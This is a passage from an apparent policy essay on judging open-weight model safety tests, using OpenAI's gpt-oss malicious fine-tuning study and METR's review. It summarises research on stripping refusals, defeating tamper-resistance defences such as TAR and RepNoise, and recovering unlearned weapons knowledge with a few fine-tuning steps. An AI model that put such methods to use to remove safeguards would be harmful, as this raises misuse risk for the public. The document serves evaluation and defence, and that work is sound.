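A fixed sum makes it easy to judge who could afford the attack, but it buys a very different share of the original training compute for different models. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b needed just over a tenth of the compute used for gpt-oss-120b, which puts its training run at a little over 210,000 H100-hours, or roughly $0.6 million to $0.8 million. An attacker with $1 million could pay for that whole run again. For a hypothetical model that took 200 million H100-hours to train, $1 million would buy less than 0.2% of the original compute.

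A rubric could instead set the budget as a share of the compute used to train the original model. European rules already treat a heavily modified model as partly new. As Tse and colleagues summarise them, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A rater would need something easier to measure, such as a share of training compute.

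If the rubric asked for a third of the training compute, the budget for gpt-oss-120b would be 700,000 H100-hours, or about $1.9 million to $2.5 million, which is within OpenAI's stated range. For gpt-oss-20b it would be only about $200,000 to $250,000, which plenty of attackers could exceed. For the hypothetical large model it would be at least $180 million. Hardly any attacker has that much to spend, and running the test would add a third to the developer's training bill.

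Setting the budget as a share of the original training compute also assumes that danger grows with the amount of extra training, which is often false. Most of the biology gains for gpt-oss came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and it isn't obvious that either needs a third of the original compute. A fixed minimum based on what plausible attackers could spend seems better. The developer can report the share next to it to show how large the attack was relative to the model.

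### Who the budget leaves out

METR asked OpenAI to clarify what it assumed about the compute, expertise and data of attackers with few resources. OpenAI defined its threat model in the published paper, and METR counted the request as met. However, the attacker in that threat model has a high compute budget, so the paper only partly answers METR's question about weaker attackers. The version of gpt-oss that had only anti-refusal training comes closest to a low-resource attack, but Wallace and colleagues give no cost for it.

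METR also pointed out that OpenAI did not ask it to consider whether gpt-oss would pose risks if someone with more resources than the imagined attacker increased its dangerous capabilities, deliberately or by accident. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights for others to build on, a case the threat model would not cover.

Such a company could have laboratory data that no criminal group could collect, and investors who would pay for a long training run. Because it wouldn't intend harm, it might never test whether its model could cause any. Once it published the model, anyone could cheaply remove the remaining refusals. This may well be a more likely route to a dangerous open model than a malicious group spending millions of dollars on its own.

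No developer can test for every company that might build on its model, but it could run one attack well above the budget it expects malicious actors to have, or state that its conclusion does not cover large commercial retraining. Either would be more informative than a threat model limited to attackers.

### How a budget ages

Computing usually gets cheaper over time, which should let a fixed sum buy a stronger attack each year, but GPU rental prices rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported increases since January of 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from Ornn. According to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, the firm's crypto arm led a funding round for Ornn, a start-up that deals in computing time, so Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in the market.

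Other evidence supports this. *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (Observer, 2026) reported in November that, according to Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, customers renewing long rentals of the GPU generation that includes the H100 had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Kress also has reason to talk up demand, but EconoTimes' index of completed rentals rose 4.6% in the 30 days to mid-October.

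If H100 prices did rise by 35%, $1 million bought about a third more computing time in January than in October. The training run for gpt-oss-120b would then have cost about $4.3 million to $5.5 million in January, which makes a "seven figures" budget look even less consistent with ruling out training from scratch. The increase may not last, since Newcomer spoke to two investors who had turned down start-ups in this market because the compute shortage might be temporary. If prices halved, the same budget would buy twice as much computing time for an attack, even though the developer's published threat model had not changed.

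Other costs can fall. Kress said that prices for tokens, the units in which AI services charge for use, had fallen nearly 60% since May. Attackers can use these services to write training data, much as OpenAI had o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols. An attacker in late 2026 might therefore pay more for GPUs and less for data. A budget in GPU-hours is unaffected by rental prices, but it still becomes outdated as chips and training methods improve.

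If a developer dates its budget and states the GPU price it used, the budget is easy to correct later. A rater could use a public rental index to convert an old dollar budget into current GPU-hours and decide whether the test still represents a realistic attacker. Newcomer reports that Silicon Data publishes an hourly rental index based on about 100 sources.

### What a rubric could require

A rubric could start by requiring a single figure for the assumed budget, because a range that spans a factor of ten can include both a modest attack and a complete training run. The developer would name the GPU, the price and the date, describe the attacker's data, expertise and infrastructure, and say which of the four tiers it means to represent.

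The developer should separately report what it actually spent. This takes little more than a short table, as the Indian-language project shows. Its developers list about 17,205 GPU-hours for one stage of fine-tuning, 763 for reinforcement learning, and a recorded total of about 53,000 for the released model. The hours were on H200s, but the total would still cost well under $1 million at any plausible price, so teams do carry out extensive retraining for less than OpenAI's assumed minimum.

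That table leaves out tests, retries and discarded runs. A report on an attack should include them, because a real attacker pays for failures too, and the number of abandoned attempts helps a rater judge how hard the testers worked. Publishing the total would give attackers little help. OpenAI published a general description of its method because it judged that high-level details carried little risk, and a count of GPU-hours reveals less.

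The most useful requirement would be to report results at several levels of spending, for example $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. OpenAI comes close to this by reporting the anti-refusal version separately from the fully trained one, but it doesn't give costs, so readers can't tell how much extra compute the second version needed. If scores stop rising after $100,000, a larger budget would probably add little, though the testers may have run out of good data or ideas, and another team with the same budget might do better. If scores are still rising at $1 million, the test has not found the model's maximum score, and the developer would need to spend more or leave a wider margin below its threshold.

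## How can a rater tell whether the testers tried hard enough?

A fine-tuned model can get a low score on a dangerous-capability test because it is weak or because the attack on it was weak, and a rater can't tell which from the score alone. Under-elicitation is when testers draw less out of a model than a real attacker could. It benefits a developer that wants to release the model, since a low score supports the release. It can happen without cheating, because testers have good reason to recheck an alarming score but can stop after a reassuring one.

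A rater has to look at how the model's score changed as the testers trained longer and tried other methods, because an attack shows only the minimum the model can reach. If fine-tuning raises a model to 60% on some benchmark, a better attack might take it to 80%. A large budget doesn't show that the testers tried hard enough, because a developer could spend all of it on one badly configured run.

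### Small changes to an attack can reverse the verdict

Much of the evidence comes from research on defences, which has the same ambiguity. A defence may survive an attack because the defence is strong or because the attack was poor.

The RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues explain that the tests covered only a narrow range of learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The test code also presented the examples in a fixed order, so repeating the attack always gave the same result, and shuffling the examples was enough to undermine the claim.

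*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a training method for removing weapons-related knowledge from a model and making it hard to relearn. Its developers claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They tested it against 28 attacks, but most were fine-tuning with different settings. Qi and colleagues, using only fine-tuning, found that TAR could fail when they changed the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices.

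If an attack works in one run out of five on average, a tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, and one who runs it five times still has a 33% chance of never seeing it work. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety scores after ordinary fine-tuning also varied surprisingly widely with changes to the set-up that seemed not to matter.

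Testers can also stop too early, since only the attacker decides how long to keep training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) compares fifteen defences by choosing a version of each that works, then continuing the same attack for three full passes through the training data. According to its subtitle, the defences erode under continued training.

### The same model under weak and strong attacks

An attack is easier to judge when researchers already know what the model can do. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that answered 70% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly. They applied eight unlearning methods, which train a model to lose particular knowledge, and saved copies at several stages. Adding one public model gave them 65 models. They then ran 11 attacks, five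 of which changed only the prompt and six of which changed the weights or internal states.

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random Misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
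| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Random guessing would score 25%. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the Representation Rerouting model had almost no relevant knowledge, but tampering restored most of its original score. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points.

The TAR model, which looks like the exception, could barely hold a conversation. It scored 0.12 on a test of long answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. A rater who sees a low dangerous-capability score should therefore also check the model's general ability after the attack.

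Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering can be used to estimate the success of prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Staff linked to the UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompt attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning still matched or beat it on 60 models. These results suggest that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompting could achieve. Longer or better fine-tuning might achieve more, however, and the fine-tuning attacks tested here recovered old knowledge instead of teaching new skills.

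Testers probably don't need hundreds of attacks. In this study, three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, so a few very different attacks may reveal most of what a long list would. Combining attacks of different types also gave the best predictions. However, every model in the study was derived from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama, and even harmful fine-tuning attacks differed from one another.

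### What a systematic search finds

For each pairing of a model with an attack, *TamperBench* searched for good attack settings by running 40 trials with different ones. It kept the trial that produced the most harmful answers among those in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 according to whether an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was.

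All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The most effective method overall, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, was the strongest attack on 14 models, so a tester who used only that method would have missed the strongest attack on the other seven. The difference would often have been small, since the three leading methods averaged 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81.

The limit on lost ability also mattered. When the researchers removed it and maximised only harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. The model would answer anything, but it had lost much of the ability that would make its answers useful. In a capability test, overtraining like this could produce a low score that doesn't reflect the model's full capability.

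The researchers deliberately weakened one attack by limiting it to 64 training steps and making only 2% of the training data harmful. Against this attack, a tuned version of a defence called Booster held Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defences they tuned in this way allowed a score of at least 0.82. A developer could truthfully report the first result and still mislead readers about how well the defence works.

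*TamperBench* mainly measures whether a model complies, so it does not show that 40 trials would find a model's maximum skill in biology. Most of its models have eight billion parameters or fewer. After smaller searches, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as compliant as smaller models from the same families.

### Why model size matters

Two models that answer the same share of dangerous requests can look equally dangerous even when one knows far more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) therefore measured compliance and knowledge separately in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They multiplied the share of dangerous requests a model answered by its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and called the product its effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference between this figure before and after an attacker removes the safeguards.

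The tests covered Llama-3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. Within the Llama family, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing safeguards barely changed it. Compliance rose from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. If the smallest and largest Llama models both complied with 95% of requests, their effective dangerous capability (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be about 0.52 and 0.81. Before the safeguards were removed, effective dangerous capability was below 0.05 for most models at every size, so tests of the released versions would have missed its increase with model size.

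A developer should therefore attack the largest model it plans to release, since a result for a smaller version may understate the risk. But large models are harder to attack properly. Dombrowski and colleagues had one eight-GPU server and could fine-tune only a compressed copy of the 405-billion-parameter model. They could not apply their other method, which edits out the internal signal linked to refusal, to this model, so they tested the most capable model with the narrowest set of attacks.

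Their measure is also crude, since a model that always complied and guessed every answer would still score 0.25. A shorter account, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), adds that their small datasets may not fully reveal what a model can do. They did no domain capability training, so the gap reflects what the models already knew.

### Signs of effort during training

A learning curve plots a model's score against the amount of training. As with results at several budgets, a flat stretch suggests that more of the same training would add little. But a curve can also level off because the benchmark has no harder questions, or because the testers set the learning rate to shrink towards zero.

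The horizontal axis can also make a score look as if it has stopped rising. Suppose a score rises by five points each time the number of training steps doubles. It gains five points between steps 1,000 and 2,000 but less than one point between steps 9,000 and 10,000. On a plot with evenly spaced steps, the curve looks flat by the end, although an attacker with ten times the budget would gain more than 16 points. Reporting scores at budgets that increase tenfold would show this gain.

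To judge a search over training settings, a rater needs to know the number of runs, the range of settings and the spread of scores. If the best result came at the edge of the range, the testers should have searched further. If two runs with the same settings differ by several points, the testers need more repeats before they can say an attack failed. A wide search is good evidence that an attack didn't fail because of bad luck or careless configuration, but it can't make up for poor training data.

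Trying several methods helps when they work in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from prepared answers, can teach facts or procedures that the model would rarely produce before training. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens things the model can already do some of the time. If both methods stop at the same score, the limit is more likely to be the model itself, though the methods may share a weakness, such as the same small dataset. Casper and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows which attack settings a serious test needs and which are redundant. They also list kinds of tampering that researchers have rarely studied alongside defences, including pruning and merging models.

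### Data, tools and repeated attempts

Casper and colleagues cite several recent studies in which the contents of the training data strongly affected how well an attack worked. For each skill that the threat model requires, a developer can state whether it had training data, where the data came from and roughly how much there was. This shows which skills had no data without making the data public. A specialist would still have to judge whether the examples were any good.

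A model also needs suitable tools and a scaffold, the software that runs the tools, tracks progress and selects what the model sees next. Testers can compare a basic scaffold with the best public one for the task. If the better scaffold raises the score by ten points, the basic one probably didn't bring the model close to its highest possible score. If the score stays the same, that is mildly reassuring, although someone may soon publish a better scaffold.

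Attackers can also use more computing power when they run the model, and the right test depends on whether they can recognise success. In a hacking puzzle, attackers know an attempt worked when they find the flag, so testers can reasonably count the share of puzzles solved at least once in 10 or 100 attempts. A novice with 100 different laboratory protocols has no such way to tell which one works. Taking the most common answer is a fairer test there, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. In either case, a rater should check how many attempts the testers made and at what number they began to extrapolate.

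### Sorting failures by cause

A failed answer may be a refusal, a mistake or a problem with the test software. Refusals are easy to fix, so testers learn almost nothing from them about the limits of a model's abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid refusals in multiple-choice tests by checking which of the four options the model gives the highest probability, even if it would have refused to answer. This doesn't work for long answers or computer tasks, where testers have to remove the refusals and read samples of the failures.

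Removing refusals can damage a model. In the same study, an AI judge typically rated fine-tuned models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although the models' multiple-choice accuracy held up. Editing out the refusal signal caused little loss of quality. Testers who see weak long answers after anti-refusal training should try a less damaging method before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

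Tool errors are harder to classify. When a model runs out of time or a program rejects its command, the cause could be a real weakness in the model or a fault in the scaffold. If testers count these failures separately, a rater can see how much of a low score an engineer might fix.

### Positive controls

In a laboratory, a positive control is a sample that should give a positive result if the test works. Testers can do the equivalent by using the same attack on a model with a known ability. If the attack fails to bring out that ability, its failure on the new model means little.

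Che and colleagues came close to this. They knew that the original Llama model scored 70%, so they could see that their tampering had recovered nearly all of the lost knowledge in some models and only part of it in others. They also mention research on password-locked models, which are trained to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Someone testing an elicitation method can try to unlock the skill without the password and compare the result with the model's performance when given the password.

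A positive control works best for hidden abilities, because no one knows in advance how much a model can learn when it is taught a new skill. For new skills, the closest substitute is to take an earlier copy of a model that later became good at the task and see whether the testers' training produces a similar gain. Success would make the method more credible, but wouldn't guarantee that it works equally well on another model.

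### The signs applied to gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues did more to draw out gpt-oss's abilities than a test of refusals would require, but their evidence is uneven.

| Sign of effort | What OpenAI reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | One, for biology | One for cybersecurity, and compute costs |
| Search over settings | Mild tuning of the anti-refusal training | A search for the biology and cybersecurity training |
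| Several methods | Reinforcement learning in both domains, supervised fine-tuning in cybersecurity | Further pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning in biology |
| Domain data | Public, internal and synthetic biology data; 264 hacking puzzles | Full coverage of the relevant skills, including real zero-days |
| Tools and scaffolds | A browser and a terminal | Scaffolds that divide the work among several agents |
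| Repeated attempts | Majority votes in biology, repeated attempts in cybersecurity | Direct evidence near the estimated 367 attempts |
| Causes of failure | A separate anti-refusal version and a list of common cyber failures | The share of failures due to each cause |
| Positive control | None for the domain training | The same training on a model with a known ability |

METR had asked OpenAI for plots of how scores change with more training in both biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues published only one, for Gryphon Free Response, the biology benchmark on which the released model refused to answer. The curve's rise therefore combines the loss of refusals with any gain in skill, so a reader can't tell whether the skill had stopped improving. The axis also shows evenly spaced training steps, which can make slow but continuing gains look like a plateau. In cybersecurity, the researchers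 used Cybench results to decide when to stop, so they presumably had the data for a second curve.

The testers used GPQA, a multiple-choice test, to check that anti-refusal training had not damaged the model. Results from Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that such a test could miss a loss of quality in longer answers. The high scores on Gryphon Free Response make serious damage unlikely, but the testers could easily check for it by comparing the model's answers to harmless open questions before and after the training.

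The cybersecurity result most needs a positive control. OpenAI plausibly attributes the small gain to the extensive tool training gpt-oss had already had, but 264 puzzles may have been too few to teach much, or the training settings may have been poor. OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by using the same puzzles to train a copy of gpt-oss from before its general tool training. A large gain would have suggested that the released model had little left to learn from this method.

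The cyber ranges have a similar problem because OpenAI had no human baseline for them, although Wallace and colleagues expected that a professional could solve all five. A score of zero can't be trusted until someone has completed a task in the test environment, because a faulty environment would also give everyone zero. OpenAI's two accounts disagree on whether any model succeeded with hints, so they don't rule out a faulty environment.

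The strongest evidence of OpenAI's effort is that it tried several approaches to cybersecurity, none of which gained much. Those attempts weren't fully independent, because they shared the same basic tools and much of the same small dataset. If the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, that would matter more in biology, where the model came much closer to the High threshold.

Outsiders can test OpenAI's estimate because anyone can download gpt-oss. *TamperBench* does not provide this check because its models come from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. If an outside team fine-tuned gpt-oss to score well above OpenAI's fine-tuned version on the same benchmark, that would prove OpenAI had not reached the model's limit. A rater would then have to ask whether the team used methods available to OpenAI in August 2025, because a developer shouldn't lose credit for missing a technique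 that nobody had invented. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence, since few outside teams have training systems or data as good as OpenAI's.

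## What does outside review of the method add?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who researches AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. METR published its own account on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. METR did a methodology review, in which outsiders examine how a developer designed and ran a test but don't repeat it.

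### What METR saw and what it could ask for

OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and preliminary results and test transcripts from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had already tried malicious fine-tuning. The reviewers then questioned the researchers in a session that lasted one hour, according to OpenAI's model card. METR lists no gpt-oss results among these materials, so it had to judge the method from its use on another model.

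OpenAI had good reason to get the reviewers' comments before it ran its experiments on gpt-oss. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises that methodology reviews are most valuable while the developer can still change the design. But early reviewers can't spot problems that arise only in the final runs. METR later compared its recommendations with the published paper, which let it see what OpenAI reported doing, but that isn't the same as checking the runs.

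OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A proposal had to improve elicitation or add evaluations, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. That is long enough to repair a benchmark or add training data, but probably too short for a laboratory trial with novices, and it may have been too short for further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. METR may therefore have left proposals off its list that it thought were worth doing.

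### What changed in the study

METR made 17 recommendations. Seven were about elicitation, six were about additional evaluations, one was a way to reduce risk, and three were requests for other information. METR marked six of the 17 as high-urgency.

| METR's high-urgency request | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Run more robustness checks on ProtocolQA | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance, and retested all the models |
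| Fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors |
| Plot how scores change with more computing power at test time | Published plots for biology and cybersecurity |
| Clarify the compute, expertise and data of attackers with few resources | Described one attacker, who has a large budget |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version with anti-refusal training only |
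| Give clear criteria for High, and justify including ProtocolQA | Explained ProtocolQA's role but did not publish the criteria |

METR counts every request here as implemented except the one for criteria, which it calls partially addressed. It says OpenAI provided a test-time plot for only one evaluation, but Wallace and colleagues published two, one for majority voting in biology and one for repeated attempts at hacking puzzles.

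The ProtocolQA repair was probably the most valuable change, because much of the case that o3 and gpt-oss fall short of High capability in biology depends on that benchmark. The faulty version had overstated the models' ability, so correcting it strengthened the case for release. Reviewers' corrections can therefore make a model look less dangerous.

In its model card, OpenAI also lists TroubleshootingBench, the benchmark based on unpublished protocols, among its responses to the request for robustness checks. It updated a virology test and tried a stronger scaffold for the cybersecurity tasks. It's harder to know which of these changes OpenAI would have made anyway. Wallace and colleagues, for example, trace the protocols with inserted errors to a weakness they had noticed in their own early experiments.

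Some of OpenAI's responses were incomplete. OpenAI says that it clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources, but left the cost estimates for later. On whether its fine-tuning had worked as well as it could, OpenAI says it consulted its own researchers about the best settings and changed them "when necessary", but it doesn't give the number of runs or the range of settings. This question was the reviewers' best opportunity to expose a weak attack, and the public still has no evidence beyond OpenAI's statement that the settings were good.

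OpenAI rejected three recommendations that reviewers had marked as high-urgency. It declined to use the stronger scaffold in all its evaluations, to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, and to run a comparison that would have scored closed models' refusals as zero. None of the three appears among METR's high-urgency requests.

Reviewers disagreed about the ProtocolQA benchmark. One proposal was to drop it because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but METR thought performance on it was especially important because o3 had not yet beaten the experts there. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it provided a safety signal the other tests did not. That seems right to me, but a rater who scored developers by the share of recommendations they accept would mark OpenAI down for it.

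### Why the tallies differ

According to METR, OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. But METR's table shows eight implemented, with five for elicitation, two for evaluations, none for mitigations and one for other information.

OpenAI says in its model card that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high-urgency. The card does not give a separate count for METR.

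The gap most likely comes from the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR leaves out of its total because OpenAI addressed it only in part. Counting it would raise METR's total from eight to nine. METR could also have taken the nine from "9 of 12" or from a private message. Neither organisation explains the difference.

OpenAI's totals are hard to reconcile with METR's in other ways. If 17 of the 22 recommendations came from METR, the other reviewers made only five. But METR marked six of its own as high-urgency, so six of OpenAI's twelve high-urgency recommendations would have to come from those five. OpenAI may have merged similar requests, or another reviewer may have given one of METR's requests a higher priority. The card's appendix also lists ten implemented items, not eleven.

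A rater shouldn't award points for such a tally. The full list of recommendations, with the developer's response to each, would be more useful. OpenAI publicly explains its decision on only three of the 11 recommendations it did not act on. When it declined a recommendation from METR, it gave METR its reasons, but METR's post doesn't describe them. By METR's count, four of its six requests for additional evaluations went unmet, and readers can't tell whether those evaluations were minor or would have changed the result.

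### How independent the reviewers were

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. It says that this did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. METR had described how the published paper differed from an earlier draft, and OpenAI, which treats drafts as confidential, asked it to remove the reference. The passage concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, the one high-urgency request that METR considers unfinished. Readers therefore can't see how OpenAI's wording on that subject changed after the reviewers commented.

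METR deserves credit for disclosing the edit. OpenAI also approved a post that criticises it for not publishing its criteria. But if a developer refused to approve a review, the public might never learn that the review existed. An agreement that let the developer remove confidential details but not block publication would be much stronger.

The limits on METR's review matter at least as much as the approval clause. OpenAI asked METR whether its justifications for the thresholds were clear and whether it had elicited the evidence properly, but not whether the justifications were valid. METR also did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. In the model card, OpenAI says it engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" its method, but "validate" is stronger than METR's account supports.

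The Frontier Model Forum uses a separate term, holistic review, for checking whether the evidence justifies a developer's safety conclusion. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group did that review. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, an online post, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research calls OpenAI's choice of experts reasonable but finds it unclear what they thought of the overall interpretation. The researcher guessed that the experts were mostly happy with the quality of the tests, but put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High in biology at perhaps 25%. Because someone can approve of a test and still doubt the conclusion, a rater should look for the reviewers' view of both.

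A rater can judge a reviewer's independence by asking who set the questions, who controlled the method, who wrote the public account and whether the reviewer disclosed any edits. By these tests, METR did well on authorship and disclosure but badly on scope. SecureBio's independence varied by project. OpenAI summarised SecureBio's findings on gpt-oss in the model card, but SecureBio wrote its own account of GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. SecureBio states in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's capabilities but that SecureBio kept control of its methodology. SecureBio now publishes principles for all its assessments, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and a rater can check its work against them.

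### Four kinds of outside involvement

Outside reviewers can go well beyond commenting on a plan. The table compares four arrangements by the errors each can expose, with open-weight examples in the last column.

| Outside involvement | Errors it can expose | Access needed | Open-weight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology review | Unsuitable benchmarks, missing training data, unclear assumptions | Drafts, data descriptions, transcripts and time with the researchers | gpt-oss, before release |
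| Outside benchmarks, run with the developer | Results that hold only on the developer's own benchmarks | Use of the developer's fine-tuned model | gpt-oss, before release |
| Fine-tuning by an outside team | A weak attack by the developer | The weights, or a service for training them, plus data and compute | Llama and Qwen models, after release |
| Testing by a government institute | Dangers that take restricted or highly specialised knowledge to recognise | Use of the model, ideally with fewer safeguards | Kimi K3, in cybersecurity |

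The Frontier Model Forum defines a methodology review as a check of whether evaluations measure what they are supposed to measure. A reviewer might ask, for instance, whether hacking puzzles test real offensive skill or just puzzle-solving. The Forum acknowledges that such a review can't catch implementation errors that appear only when someone runs the test. For those errors, it describes replication, in which outsiders rerun key evaluations, especially when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. Replication could have settled whether OpenAI's cyber ranges worked properly.

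SecureBio reviewed the method and tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Besides fixed question sets, its assessment included long biology design tasks, agentic tasks, and manual probing. Because SecureBio was involved, the comparison with o3 did not depend entirely on OpenAI's own benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues write that they ran the automated tests "together" with SecureBio, so these were not a fully independent check.

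A more basic limitation of outside benchmarks is that they can't correct for poor fine-tuning by the developer. SecureBio tested a model that OpenAI had trained, so if OpenAI had used poor data or the wrong learning rate, the model would have scored too low on SecureBio's questions as well as on OpenAI's. An outside team can expose this kind of failure by doing its own fine-tuning. Che and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models themselves, though long after Meta had released them.

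Government testing is defined by who does the testing, so an institute could use any of the other methods. Its advantage is access to expertise that companies may lack, including classified knowledge. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's closed model o1 before release in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes agreements between five large developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards.

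OpenAI was already working with the UK institute when it prepared gpt-oss. According to OpenAI, the institute's staff tried to break the biosecurity safeguards on its prototypes from May 2025 until the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the teams met about once a week. They were testing safeguards for hosted systems, most of which would no longer work once a model's weights were published. OpenAI doesn't list any government institute among the reviewers of its gpt-oss method.

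The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since worked with CAISI on a preliminary assessment of the open-weight Kimi K3. They found that it trailed the leading US closed models in cyber capability. This is useful, but a rater can't infer from it how much better the model would become if a capable attacker trained it further.

### Is outside fine-tuning the only strong evidence?

A developer's most likely mistake is to attack its own model too weakly. Reviewers who read a draft may suspect this, but testers who receive a finished model may be unable to tell. Only a separate attack can show that more training, other data or different settings would have produced a stronger model.

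As with attacks on the published gpt-oss, a failed attempt by outsiders proves little unless the outsiders are about as capable as the developer. A month on a rented eight-GPU server would be enough for anti-refusal training, but not for a serious attempt to match an attacker with millions of dollars and OpenAI's training system. The Frontier Model Forum warns that even rerunning a developer's evaluations thoroughly takes substantial time and computing resources.

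The Forum also gives security reasons for restricting access, and lists model weights among the things developers should protect. This objection is weaker when the developer plans to publish the weights a few weeks later, but it still has some force because the test might show that the model is too dangerous to release, and a leak would then be irreversible. A version trained to be good at biological weapons tasks would need protection even if the original model were released. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting outsiders submit training data and settings, which would also let a small team use the developer's training system.

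The objection that there are too few reviewers is harder to answer. According to the Forum, few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of biology or hacking, and few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. This shortage may partly explain why OpenAI used SecureBio in two roles for gpt-oss. If every open-weight developer had to find an outside team to repeat its attack, many would probably end up with a weak team. The Forum's members would bear the costs of outside review, so they have an interest in stressing its difficulties, but the shortage is plausible.

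The Forum suggests matching the effort to the danger. Checking the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from a threshold, but a model close to one might also need testing by independent methods. On that reasoning, gpt-oss needed more outside work in biology than in cybersecurity, because o3 was close to High in biology. SecureBio's benchmarks partly met that need, but an outside fine-tuning run in biology, even a modest one, would have addressed the bigger uncertainty.

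A methodology review can catch errors that outside fine-tuning would miss. An outside team that fine-tuned gpt-oss and then scored it on the faulty version of ProtocolQA would have repeated the benchmark's error, which a methodology review is designed to find. Outside fine-tuning is the strongest check on whether the developer tried hard enough, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks measure danger or that the conclusion follows from them. *Frontier AI auditing*, a report on outside checks of AI companies, proposes graded levels of assurance and deep access to non-public information. The graded levels are a useful idea, since a rater would learn more from a label stating what the outsiders did than from the phrase "externally reviewed".

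### Reviews that carry over and tests that come too late

Developers may also reuse an old assessment for a new model. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify text, it decided that its earlier worst-case work still applied because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. That is reasonable, since attackers could already download the original models. The same reasoning would be a poor argument for a more capable model trained from scratch, even if the developer used the same attack that METR had reviewed.

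Once the weights are public, outsiders can test them without the developer's permission. If they find a better attack, it will be too late to change the release decision, but their result could correct the published estimate, warn people who defend against misuse, and help raters judge how far to trust the developer's next test.

Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a developer gives partial access to a model before a full open release so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. During this stage, the developer could let outside teams fine-tune the model through a service it controls. If a team produced a far more dangerous version than the developer had, the developer could still keep the weights private.

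## Which results should a developer have to publish?

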